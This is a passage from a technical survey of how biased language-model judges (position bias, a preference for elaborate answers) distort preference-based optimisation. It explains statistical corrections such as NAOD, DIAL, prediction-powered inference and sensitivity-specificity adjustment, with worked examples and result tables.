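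Rules that seek large gaps can still run into this problem, because they predict the gap with a model fitted to the judge's own labels. DRTS pairs the best option in one random draw of the utility with the worst option in another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible win probability. Melikidze and colleagues designed both rules to build chatbot training data with labels from a language model, and they matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the data. But if the judge favours elaborate answers, the widest predicted gaps will tend to be between good, elaborate answers and poor, terse ones, and we cannot tell from such pairs how much of the gap is due to elaboration. An optimiser also has to determine which of the two best settings is better, and this kind of data does not settle that.

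Uncertainty sampling, which seeks unpredictable answers, can work well with human labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), it started slowly on a dataset of human preferences but eventually came close to the best method. A non-adaptive D-optimal design did well early but then improved little.

The benefit of active selection also depends on where the noise enters. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) compares noise added after the agent has computed a utility with noise in the utility itself. Active selection could beat random selection when the noise was added afterwards, but at almost every noise level it did no better when the noise was in the utility. The noise was random, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a bias, but it shows that active selection can lose its advantage when errors arise earlier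 than the observation model assumes.

### Always showing the best setting first

Some programs compare each new setting, the challenger, with the best one so far, the incumbent. If the program always shows the incumbent first and the judge has a κ of 0.8, a challenger that is better by $g$ wins with log-odds of $g - 0.8$.

| Challenger's true lead | Wins with no position bias | Wins if the incumbent is always first | Wins if the order is random |
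|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 83% | 69% | 80% |

A challenger with a lead of 0.8 wins only half of its comparisons, although a person without position bias would pick it 69% of the time. A challenger with a lead of 0.4 wins a single comparison 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time.

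An ordinary fit overestimates the incumbent's lead over every challenger by 0.8, so the search may abandon a region that contains better settings. The effect is worst late in a session, when few challengers are better than the incumbent by as much as 0.8. The program may then appear to have converged because no challenger seems to beat the incumbent.

A judge that favours the second position causes the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini's κ was about −1.2 on machine-written summaries. With that value, a challenger that is worse by 1 still beats the incumbent 55% of the time, so the program would keep replacing good settings with worse ones. Randomising the order removes both problems, although the shrinkage described earlier remains.

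### When balanced errors stop balancing

Changing the display can partly fix position bias. Other errors are harder to fix, so a researcher might check the judge against human labels on a reference set before letting the optimiser choose the pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, explain why a judge that passes this check can still mislead the optimiser.

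They describe each option by a list of features and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them. Let $X$ be the features of A minus those of B, and let $\theta^*$ be the human weights. People pick A with probability $p^* = \sigma(X^\top\theta^*)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The judge picks A with probability $q$, and its discrepancy is

$$\delta = q - p^*$$

With many answers, a Bradley-Terry fit to the judge's labels settles on weights $\theta$ for which

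$$E\left[(q - p_\theta)\,X\right] = 0$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and the average runs over the pairs that the optimiser asks about. If $\theta$ equals $\theta^*$, the left-hand side becomes $E[\delta X]$. The fit therefore recovers the human weights only if this moment is zero. The errors don't have to be zero on every pair, but they have to cancel along each feature.

Suppose A is one step brighter than B in every pair, so $X = 1$, and people don't care about brightness, so $p^* = 0.5$. The judge picks the brighter picture 60% of the time for portraits and 40% of the time for landscapes. The discrepancies are +0.1 and −0.1. If the two kinds are equally common,

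$$E[\delta X] = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) = 0$$

and the fit correctly gives brightness no weight. If the optimiser asks about portraits 80% of the time, the moment is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 0.06$$

The judge now picks the brighter picture in 56% of comparisons, so the fit gives brightness a weight of 0.24, even though the judge has not changed. In general, let $\omega$ be the ratio of a pair's frequency in the optimiser's questions to its frequency in the reference set. The new moment equals the old one plus the reference-set average of $(\omega - 1)\,\delta X$. The shift in the weights is the new moment divided by the average curvature of the log-likelihood, here $0.06/0.25 = 0.24$.

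Even an error that is the same on every pair can cancel out in one set of questions but not in another. In an example by Du and colleagues, the judge picks A 10 percentage points too often on three types of pair, with $X$ equal to 3, 2 and −1. The moment is zero if the types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, but 0.13 if they are equally common.

Calibration in the usual sense is a different check and doesn't solve the problem. A judge is calibrated if people pick A in 60% of the pairs where it gives A a 60% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the judge gives A a 50% chance in every pair, while people pick A in 40% of one kind of pair and 60% of another. With equal numbers of both kinds, the judge is perfectly calibrated, yet fitting a model to its answers reveals nothing about what people prefer. If the optimiser then takes 80% of its pairs from the first kind, people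 pick A in 44% of the pairs it takes, so the judge is no longer calibrated on them.

### Choosing pairs that separate preference from bias

Du and colleagues propose a selection rule called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD). In statistics, a nuisance is a quantity that an analyst has to estimate but isn't interested in. Here, the nuisance is the judge's bias. The rule works in five steps.

1. Past pairs with both human and judge labels provide a representation $W$ of what sways the judge. The human log-odds are $X^\top\theta$ and the judge's are $X^\top\theta + W^\top a$, where $a$ measures the strength of the bias.
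2. For any proposed set of pairs, the program computes three blocks of statistical information: $A$ about the human weights $\theta$, $D$ about the bias $a$, and $C$ for the overlap between them.
3. It subtracts the part of the evidence about $\theta$ that a change in the bias could imitate. The information that remains is $I = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$.
4. It weights the remaining uncertainty by its effect on the policy, which is the rule that turns utilities into choices. An error in $\theta$ that would not change any choice does not count. The resulting criterion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(G I^{-1})$, where $G$ measures how strongly each direction of $\theta$ affects the policy.
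5. It picks the set of pairs with the lowest value, collects the judge's answers, and estimates $\theta$ and $a$ together from these answers and some new human labels.

The three types of pair from the earlier example illustrate the subtraction. The judge adds the same amount to the log-odds of A every time, as in the constant-κ model. Du and colleagues' Target-info rule is NAOD without step 3. The shares and information values below follow from their set-up, in which the designed rules must give each type a share of at least 5%.

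| Rule | Share of pairs with $X$ = 3, 2, −1 | Information before subtraction | Information after subtraction | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-info | 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.25 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| NAOD | 46%, 5%, 49% | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.43 |

Target-info almost always selects pairs with $X = 3$, because a large difference in features usually makes an answer informative. In those pairs the feature and the bias both favour A, so a win for A could be due to either. Target-info ignores this overlap and does worse here than equal shares. NAOD balances such pairs with others in which the feature favours B. In 6,000 simulated datasets at each of four sizes, the average losses were close to the predictions.

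The simulations also suggest that the final fit matters more than the choice of pairs. In a version with two features, leaving the bias out of the fit raised the loss from 0.70 to 27.6.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Du and colleagues used 49,635 of its comparisons. An archive also holds verdicts from 17 language-model judges on these comparisons. They tested 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 new human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data. Every selection rule used the same final fit, which included the bias.

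The main measure is proxy regret, the loss from using the learned policy instead of one based on reference weights. These weights come from a separate set of human votes, so they are an estimate of what people want. Accuracy is the share of held-out human votes predicted correctly.

| Selection rule | Proxy regret, in thousandths | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
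| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret is 29.1% lower than Target-info's overall, and lower in 14 of the 15 splits. Its accuracy is only 0.06 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10), and the interval for its accuracy difference from random selection includes zero. Du and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when a predicted winner changes, while a better probability for the same winner reduces other losses. But an optimiser that has to recommend one setting may not benefit much from better probabilities. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) similarly notes that simple baselines can be competitive when models start with a lot of pretrained knowledge.

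The results do not support the general claim that active search amplifies bias. D-optimal design and Target-info both had much lower regret than random selection, even though neither accounts for bias when choosing pairs. Entropy sampling did badly, as expected from the argument about near-ties, but bias may not be the reason. Two options with nearly equal utilities often have similar features too, and then even an unbiased answer reveals little about the weights. Small batches of human labels also made the starting model worse, which suggests that the fit is unstable when it has little information.

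NAOD's advantage depends on the budget and the judge. Its regret was 50% lower than Target-info's with 32 human and 256 judge labels, but 15% lower with 128 human and 1,024 judge labels. In the two settings with at least 256 human and 1,024 judge labels, D-optimal design had slightly lower regret than NAOD, though the difference could be due to chance. NAOD's gain was largest for judges whose bias was hard to separate from human preferences, such as the base version of Llama-3-8B, and absent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. All 17 judges are open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, so the benefit for current judges is unknown.

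The test also gave every rule 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels, which did not count towards the budgets. Most preference-based sessions have no comparable data. Du and colleagues simulated what happens when the bias model comes from less data, using 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels.

| Past pairs used to learn the bias | Loss of NAOD minus loss of Target-info |
|---|---|
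| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04, within the margin of error |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

With 240 or 480 past pairs, NAOD performs worse than the rule it was meant to improve. It relies on the learned bias to decide which pairs are safe, so mistakes in the bias model lead it to choose the wrong pairs. NAOD also chooses all its pairs before seeing any new answers, and its guarantees assume this. A preference-based optimiser chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, so the guarantees would not directly apply.

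### Guidance that real measurements can correct

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* reports a more reassuring result for a different use of a language model. In its method, LGBO, misleading guidance does only bounded harm. The language model outputs promising regions, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The program raises the predicted average in each region by the confidence times the prediction's current standard deviation, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. It then picks a setting and measures the real objective there.

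Suppose the region is a single setting with a prior standard deviation of 1, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model is always fully confident. The guidance raises the prediction by 1 before any measurements, by 0.45 after one measurement of that setting, and by 0.22 after five. A wrong suggestion can waste some experiments, but those experiments reduce the suggestion's influence.

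The theorem bounds the total regret over $T$ rounds, which is the sum of the shortfalls from the best setting:

$$R_T \le \sqrt{8\,T\,\beta_T(B)\,\gamma_T}$$

Here $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ measurements could give about the objective, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and $B$ limits the size and roughness of the objective. Misleading guidance adds its own size, measured in the same way, to $B$. If the guidance is half as large as $B$, the bound rises by at most half.

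This result assumes that the objective suits the kernel and that each measurement equals the true objective plus noise that averages zero. The theorem also covers only one piece of guidance, fixed at the start, whereas LGBO gets a new region in every round, and the experiments use a different search rule from the theorem's. The published proof also has a gap, because it replaces regret on the objective with regret on the objective minus the guidance without accounting for the difference. Adding the guidance back to the prediction before choosing the next setting repairs the proof when the guidance is fixed.

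Poor guidance, in the form of randomly chosen regions, slowed the search on a chromatography task. With useful guidance, LGBO reached 90% of the best observed value within 6 rounds of optimising a battery electrolyte in the laboratory, while the other methods needed more than 10.

LGBO's bound on total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds for common smooth kernels, so the average loss per round approaches zero. This guarantee does not carry over to a judge that labels comparisons, because the judge's answers are then the only measurements. If the judge adds $cx$ to the utility, its errors relative to the human target do not average to zero, and the theorem's assumption about noise fails. An optimiser that settles on the setting the judge ranks highest loses 0.5 in every further round if that setting is 0.5 worse for people than the best one.

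## Can judge bias be separated from human utility?

One way to correct for a judge's bias is to give the bias its own term in the observation model and estimate it together with the utility. This works for position bias, because a program can show the judge the same pair in both orders. The method fails for a bias such as a preference for elaborate answers, because no number of comparisons by that judge is enough to separate the effect of an option's quality from the effect of the bias.

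### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose that the judge picks option $a$, shown first, over option $b$ with log-odds

$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa$$

where $\theta$ is human utility, $x$ is a covariate such as elaboration, $c$ is the strength of the judge's taste for it, and $\kappa$ is the bonus for the first position. Proposition 2 of *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* takes any number $\delta$, adds $\delta x_i$ to the utility of every option $i$, and subtracts $\delta$ from $c$. The log-odds then change by

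$$\delta x_a-\delta x_b-\delta\,(x_a-x_b)=0$$

Every choice probability therefore stays the same, so we cannot distinguish the old values from the new ones with any set of comparisons. The data determine only the apparent utility $\theta+cx$, up to a constant, and the position term $\kappa$. Unlike the display order, an option's $x$ is the same in every comparison, so $\theta$ and $cx$ always appear as a sum.

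The judge from the earlier two-option example picks the terse option A over the elaborate option B 22% of the time. The table gives three explanations.

| Judge's taste $c$ | Human utility of A minus B | Judge picks A | People would pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | +0.50 | 22% | 62% |
| 1.28 | 0 | 22% | 50% |
| 0 | −1.28 | 22% | 22% |

All three fit the judge's answers perfectly, but the top row recommends A and the bottom row recommends B.

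The paper checked the result on real verdicts from four open-weight judges. For each of 48 pools of options, it fixed $c$ at a series of values, refitted everything else, and recorded the best log-likelihood at each value. The resulting curve, called the profile likelihood, is measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat makes the data 2.7 times as probable. In every pool, the curve varied by 0.0000 nats over a range of 2 in $c$. It was just as flat in the largest pools, which had 6,320 comparisons, as in the smallest, which had 240. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the test mainly confirms that real fits have no hidden source of information about $c$.

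Using a Gaussian process doesn't remove the problem. If $f$ is the utility function over the sliders, adding $\delta x$ to $f$ and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ still leaves the likelihood unchanged. The kernel then influences how the fit divides the effect between $f$ and $c$, because it makes some utility functions more probable than others under the prior. The kernel reflects the researcher's assumptions about smoothness, which are not evidence about what people like.

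### How the prior chooses

A Bayesian fit still reports a single value of $c$, because its priors favour small utilities and a small $c$. Let $\lambda$ be the prior precision (one over the variance) of each utility, $\tau$ the prior standard deviation of $c$, and $\phi=\theta+cx$ the apparent utility. With $N$ options and $\phi$ known, the most probable value is

$$\hat c=\frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\tau^{-2}}$$

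With the paper's usual settings, $\lambda=1$ and $\tau^{-2}=0.1$, the two-option example gives $\hat c=1.07$ and an estimated human preference for B of 0.21. With the same judge answers but $\tau^{-2}=1$, $\hat c$ falls to 0.43 and the estimated preference for B rises to 0.85.

When every option is either terse or elaborate, the formula's ratio of covariance to variance is the average apparent utility of the elaborate options minus that of the terse ones. In a pool of 30 options, half of them elaborate, $\hat c$ is 98.7% of this difference. The correction therefore attributes nearly all of the difference to the judge's taste and makes the two groups' average utilities about equal.

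The correction is right if people value the two groups equally on average. But suppose people prefer the elaborate group by 1.5 on average and the judge adds another 1. The ordinary fit then overrates elaborate options by 1, while the corrected fit subtracts about 2.5 and underrates them by 1.5, a larger error.

### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

The Moon benchmark was designed so that elaboration is nearly uncorrelated with quality, as the prior assumes. The correction worked well there on the five cheap judges that were competent but strongly biased. The table shows how many of the five best overviews each fit recovered.

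| Judge | Ordinary fit | Corrected fit | Pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% | 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% | 5 |

The gains range from 20 to 32 percentage points. Only those for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own, because the other judges have five pools or fewer, too few for an exact test to reach the 5% level. The average gain across the five judges, 24 points, is also significant when each judge counts as one observation. A much simpler method, which removes the part of the fitted score that length predicts, did equally well. On a second set of pools, with statements about Python and algorithms, the correction raised Llama's recovery from 46% to 72%.

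The correction lowers recovery when there is nothing to correct. Recovery fell from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias, and from 93% to 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

It also made results worse where longer texts tend to be better. On SummEval, where people rated machine-written summaries, recovery fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the share of the top two recovered fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and may itself favour longer answers.

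In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between human utility and the covariate increased. It became a loss at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of options. To use these figures as a threshold, a researcher needs to know the correlation on her own task, which she can't estimate from the judge's labels.

### Showing the same content in two renderings

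One way to separate judge bias from human utility is to have the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two versions have the same human utility, that utility cancels in the comparison. With random display order, or with $\kappa$ in the model, the judge's remaining preference for the elaborate version is $c$. If $c$ is 1.78, the judge would pick the elaborate version 86% of the time. The estimate of $c$ then also applies to comparisons between different contents.

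*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* fitted the same verdicts twice, once with a separate utility for each version and once with a shared utility for both versions of the same content. The table shows how much the log-likelihood varied for values of $c$ within 1 of its estimate.

| Contents, each in two versions | Separate utilities | Shared utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
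| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

If the curve is roughly a parabola, 10.8 nats correspond to a standard error for $c$ of about 0.22, and 172.7 nats to about 0.05. A strong prior on the utilities still distorts the estimate. With 40 contents, the estimate differed from the prior-free value by an average of 0.09 at a prior precision of 0.2, and 0.66 at a precision of 5. But this is ordinary shrinkage, which weakens with more data.

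The data alone do not establish that the two versions have the same human utility. On the Moon task, their utility is equal by definition because the added clauses don't count towards quality. If readers find the elaborate version clearer or more tiresome, their preference becomes part of the estimated bias, and the correction removes it.

This limits the method's use in preference-based optimisation. An optimiser that tunes a report's content could render each report in two styles, provided that style doesn't matter to the reader. But if an optimiser is tuning a photo's brightness, it can't vary brightness in this way, because a brighter version is a different setting that the user may well prefer.

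### A gate that decides when to correct

When no such pairs are available, the paper recommends a small set of anchor labels. The program fits the model with and without the correction, and keeps the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. To measure how often this check is wrong, the paper drew 100 sets of anchors for each of 60 pools, using five judges. It did this for pools where elaboration was unrelated to quality, so correcting should help, and for pools where elaboration was a legitimate sign of quality.

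| Anchor labels | Correction turned on where it should help | Turned on where it would hurt | Average recovery where it should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 of 6,000 | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 of 6,000 | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 of 6,000 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 of 6,000 | 74% |

The gate almost never makes a harmful correction, but it also misses many useful ones. Always correcting the pools in the last column would have recovered 85% of the best options. Decisions on the same pool are not independent, so the zeros in these 6,000 decisions are weaker evidence than they would be in as many independent ones. Zero failures in 60 pools is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6% of pools.

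Forty anchors cost about $0.14 at a strong judge's prices, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons for one pool. The cost per pool falls if later pools can reuse the decision, but they can do so only if the relation between elaboration and quality stays the same. Human labels would cost more, but if a strong judge supplies the anchors, the gate tests agreement with that judge, and its preferences may also differ from those of the people concerned.

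### Estimating the bias from human labels

Human labels can do more than decide whether to turn on a correction. A person's answer depends on $\theta$ without the added $cx$, which is exactly what the judge's answers lack. If many judge labels have already determined the apparent utility $\phi$, a person picks $a$ over $b$ with log-odds

$$(\phi_a-\phi_b)-c\,(x_a-x_b)$$

and $c$ is the only unknown. In the two-option example, people pick A 62% of the time, so their log-odds are 0.5 while the judge's are −1.28, and $c$ must be 1.78.

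Under this model, the standard error of $c$ from $n$ human labels is at best $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.32 with 40 labels and 0.10 with 400. Only pairs with one terse and one elaborate option help estimate $c$, because $c$ drops out when both options have the same $x$. The calculation assumes that people and the judge use the same log-odds scale and differ only in the weight they give $x$.

A test on LLMBar used a similar approach, fitting a logistic model to predict the human choice from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and the differences in length and formatting, then evaluating it on held-out pairs. Agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86% in one group of deliberately misleading pairs and from 63% to 80% in another. On ordinary pairs it fell from 94% to 93%. So a correction learned from human labels can help where length misleads the judge, with little loss elsewhere, though the researcher still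 has to know which features to include.

### Learning from disagreements between judges

If nobody knows which features bias the judges, their disagreements may help identify them. Suppose two judges share human utility $\theta$, except that one adds $1.5x$ and the other adds $0.5x$, where $x$ measures elaboration. The average of their utilities is $\theta+x$ and the difference is $x$, so subtracting the difference from the average gives $\theta$. But the judges' answers don't show how much of the difference to subtract, because adding $\delta x$ to human utility and subtracting $\delta$ from both judges' bias coefficients would leave all their answers unchanged. A few human labels can determine the right amount.

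Cai and colleagues generalise this idea in DIAL. The method first estimates each judge's utilities with that judge's position effect removed. It then splits these utilities into a consensus, which all judges share to some degree, and one or more patterns of disagreement. Cai and colleagues assume that human utility is a weighted combination of these components, and they use human labels to determine the weights. In the simplest version, human utility is a rescaled consensus, so there is only one weight. The human comparisons don't have to cover every option, as long as they are enough to determine the weights.

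This fails when all the judges share a bias. If both judges in the example added 1 for elaboration, that bias would cancel in their difference, and no combination of their utilities would recover $\theta$. The consensus-only version cannot remove the average of the judges' biases even when the two biases differ.

The adaptive version of DIAL therefore lets human labels change the patterns themselves. It weights the judges' answers relative to the human ones, choosing the weight by estimating how well a model fitted with each candidate would predict a held-out human answer. At one extreme it uses only human labels, and at the other it learns the patterns from the judges alone and then calibrates them to people.

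### When anchoring to judges beats human labels alone

Cai and colleagues also calculate when this last approach, called anchoring, is better than using human labels alone. With $N$ options, a human-only fit has $N-1$ free utilities, and with $n$ human labels its expected excess prediction loss is about $(N-1)/2n$. Anchoring estimates only $d$ weights, so its loss from limited data is about $d/2n$. But it also has a loss $\Delta$ that no amount of human data removes, because the judges' patterns cannot fully represent human utility. Anchoring is better when

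$$n\Delta<\frac{N-1-d}{2}$$

The next table applies this to 20 options, one weight and a $\Delta$ of 0.01 nats per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 log-odds on close pairs.

| Human labels | Excess loss, human labels only | Excess loss, anchored to judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3,200 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

Anchoring helps a lot when human labels are scarce but hurts when they are plentiful. With a $\Delta$ of 0.001, the break-even point would be 9,000 labels instead of 900. The formula is a large-sample approximation and assumes the judges' patterns are already known.

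The tests used the 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena (20 chatbots after preprocessing), MT-Bench (6) and PandaLM (5). On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even with few human labels. The human-only fit needed 800 labels to give finite estimates in every random split of the data.

With 800 or more labels, the advantage over human labels alone seems modest. Cai and colleagues measure agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A rival method that also combines human labels with the judges' consensus improved tau by 0.017 to 0.056 over the human-only fit, equivalent to correcting the order of about two to five of the 190 pairs of chatbots. Adaptive DIAL's tau was within 0.013 of that method's.

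When the judges supplied only 2,000 answers, the anchored version hardly improved as human labels increased, because it could not correct a poor consensus. The adaptive version did improve, which is a good reason to prefer it when the judges' reliability is unknown. The tests pool all human votes into one ranking, and the paper also reports subgroups of people for whom the shared calibration worked poorly. An optimiser for one person could have the same problem if it uses a calibration learned from many people.

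### How many human labels can a judge save?

A researcher who needs only one average, such as how often people would pick a new setting over the old one, can use a simpler correction called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the judge's average over many pairs and then adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a smaller set:

$$\hat w=\frac1N\sum_{i}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

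Here $s$ is 1 if people pick the new setting and 0 otherwise, $\tilde s$ is the same for the judge, $N$ is the number of pairs with only a judge label, and $n$ is the number with both. Suppose the judge picks the new setting in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs, the judge picks it 58% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time, so the corrected estimate is 60% − (58% − 50%) = 52%. If both sets are random samples from the same population of pairs, the estimate is unbiased, however biased the judge is.

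The judge's accuracy still affects how many human labels this takes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the largest possible reduction in human labels depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and judge labels. With unlimited judge labels and optimal weights on the two sources, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of human labels alone. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by 36%.

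Their main result is that no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This holds for binary scores, and a slightly weaker version holds for judges that give continuous scores. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is wrong on 10% of its verdicts. At best, the judge catches every real failure and wrongly rejects another 10% of answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between judge and human scores is then 0.44, and each human label is equivalent to 1.8 labels used without the judge. If both are right 99% of the time, each label is equivalent to 1.98, just under the limit of 2.

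In experiments on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it evaluates.

The condition matters less for the close comparisons in an optimiser's late rounds. An option that wins half of its comparisons counts as a model with 50% accuracy, so the limit does not apply to any judge that is better than chance. But judges' agreement with people is often low on such pairs, and the correlation is then low too. At a 50% win rate, a judge that errs equally often in both directions saves 9% of human labels if it agrees with people 65% of the time, and 64% if it agrees 90% of the time.

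Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge with a high agreement rate can still need correction. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, all of its errors could favour the same option, biasing that option's win rate by 15 percentage points. Such a judge is guaranteed to rank two options correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points.

### Correcting a win rate when the pairs change

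Prediction-powered inference can fail if people label a different mix of pairs from the one the researcher wants to know about. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing that can cope with some of these changes. It needs two error measures, which come from pairs with both human and judge labels. Sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that the judge records a win when people do, and specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it records a loss when people do. If the judge's raw win rate is $\hat p$, the corrected rate is

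$$\hat w=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the true win rate is 50%. The judge's expected win rate is then 60%, and the formula gives $0.3/0.6$, or 50%. The table shows what happens if the human-labelled pairs have a different win rate. The calculation uses the judge's expected answers and the unweighted form of prediction-powered inference.

| Win rate on the human-labelled pairs | Prediction-powered estimate | Estimate by Lee and colleagues |
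|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 50% |

This robustness reduces precision, because the method uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the win rate. The next table gives the number of human labels the method needs to match the precision of 100 human labels used alone, assuming a true win rate of 50%, unlimited judge labels, and equal sensitivity and specificity.

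| Sensitivity and specificity | Prediction-powered inference, best weights | Method of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 91 | 1,011 |
| 80% | 64 | 178 |
| 85.4% | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 36 | 56 |
| 95% | 19 | 23 |

When a judge's accuracy is below 85.4%, ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels gives a more precise estimate than this method. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the task matters as much as the judge. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the bias for all six chatbots tested. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

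The method assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the pairs change, which is doubtful during a search. Suppose both are 0.9 on varied early pairs but fall to 0.6 on close pairs later. If people prefer a new setting in 70% of the later comparisons, the judge chooses it in 54%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives only 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and an extension lets them differ between groups of outputs. A researcher could group pairs by closeness or by which option is more elaborate, but would then need enough human labels for each group.

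### From one win rate to a whole utility function

An optimiser has to compare many settings, including untried ones, and the judge's bias can differ at each, so correcting a single average is not enough. Correcting the win rates of 20 settings separately, with 100 human labels each, takes 2,000 labels. Prediction-powered inference has no rule for carrying a correction from one setting to another, so those labels can't be used to correct the win rate of a twenty-first.

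Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, show how to correct the scores of a fixed set of options together. Their method can estimate several kinds of score, including an option's average probability of beating the others, which González and colleagues use to choose a final recommendation. This score doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. A judge can supply the initial predictions, and human labels correct them.

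For an average win rate, the standard correction replaces the judge's prediction $\hat\mu$ for each pair with

$$\hat\mu+\frac{S}{\pi}\,(Y-\hat\mu)$$

where $S$ is 1 if a person labelled the pair and 0 otherwise, $Y$ is the person's answer, and $\pi$ is the probability that the pair was sent to a person. Suppose the judge predicts an 80% chance of winning for every pair, a random quarter of the pairs go to people, and people pick the option 60% of the time. The average correction is $0.25\times(0.6-0.8)/0.25=-0.2$, which gives the right answer of 60%.

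This works only if every relevant pair has some chance of getting a human label. That chance may depend on the pair's recorded features, but among pairs with the same features it must not depend on how the person would answer. Frauen and colleagues also assume that the observations are independent draws. An optimiser picks each question based on earlier answers, so their confidence intervals would need further justification in a search.

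When the settings vary continuously, the researcher must also make an assumption about how the bias changes between them. She could model the difference between human and judge utility as a smooth function and estimate it from human labels at a few settings. The bias term $cx$ is the simplest such model, and the patterns in DIAL are another. Du and colleagues' NAOD, which chooses pairs that make bias and preference easier to distinguish, also needs a description of what biases the judge. If the assumption is wrong, the correction may be accurate near the settings with human labels and wrong elsewhere.

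The search can prevent people from labelling the pairs that matter most. If a judge is biased against dark pictures, the optimiser soon stops proposing them, and a person who sees only later proposals can't show that she prefers dark ones. Sending people a few randomly chosen settings throughout the session avoids this, but the labels have to be frequent enough. When only 1% of pairs in a region go to people, each answer there gets a weight of 100 in the correction, so a single misclick can shift the estimate considerably.

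## How do model-driven and human-driven sessions differ?

If a language model and the person it replaces disagree on the third comparison, the optimiser may show them different settings from the fourth comparison on. Agreement on a fixed list of pairs is therefore weak evidence of how close the two recommendations will be. The most direct test would run the same optimiser once with people and once with a model, then compare the recommendations. None of the studies below does this. Two of them gave people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same task, and the others tested optimisers only on simulated users.

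### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

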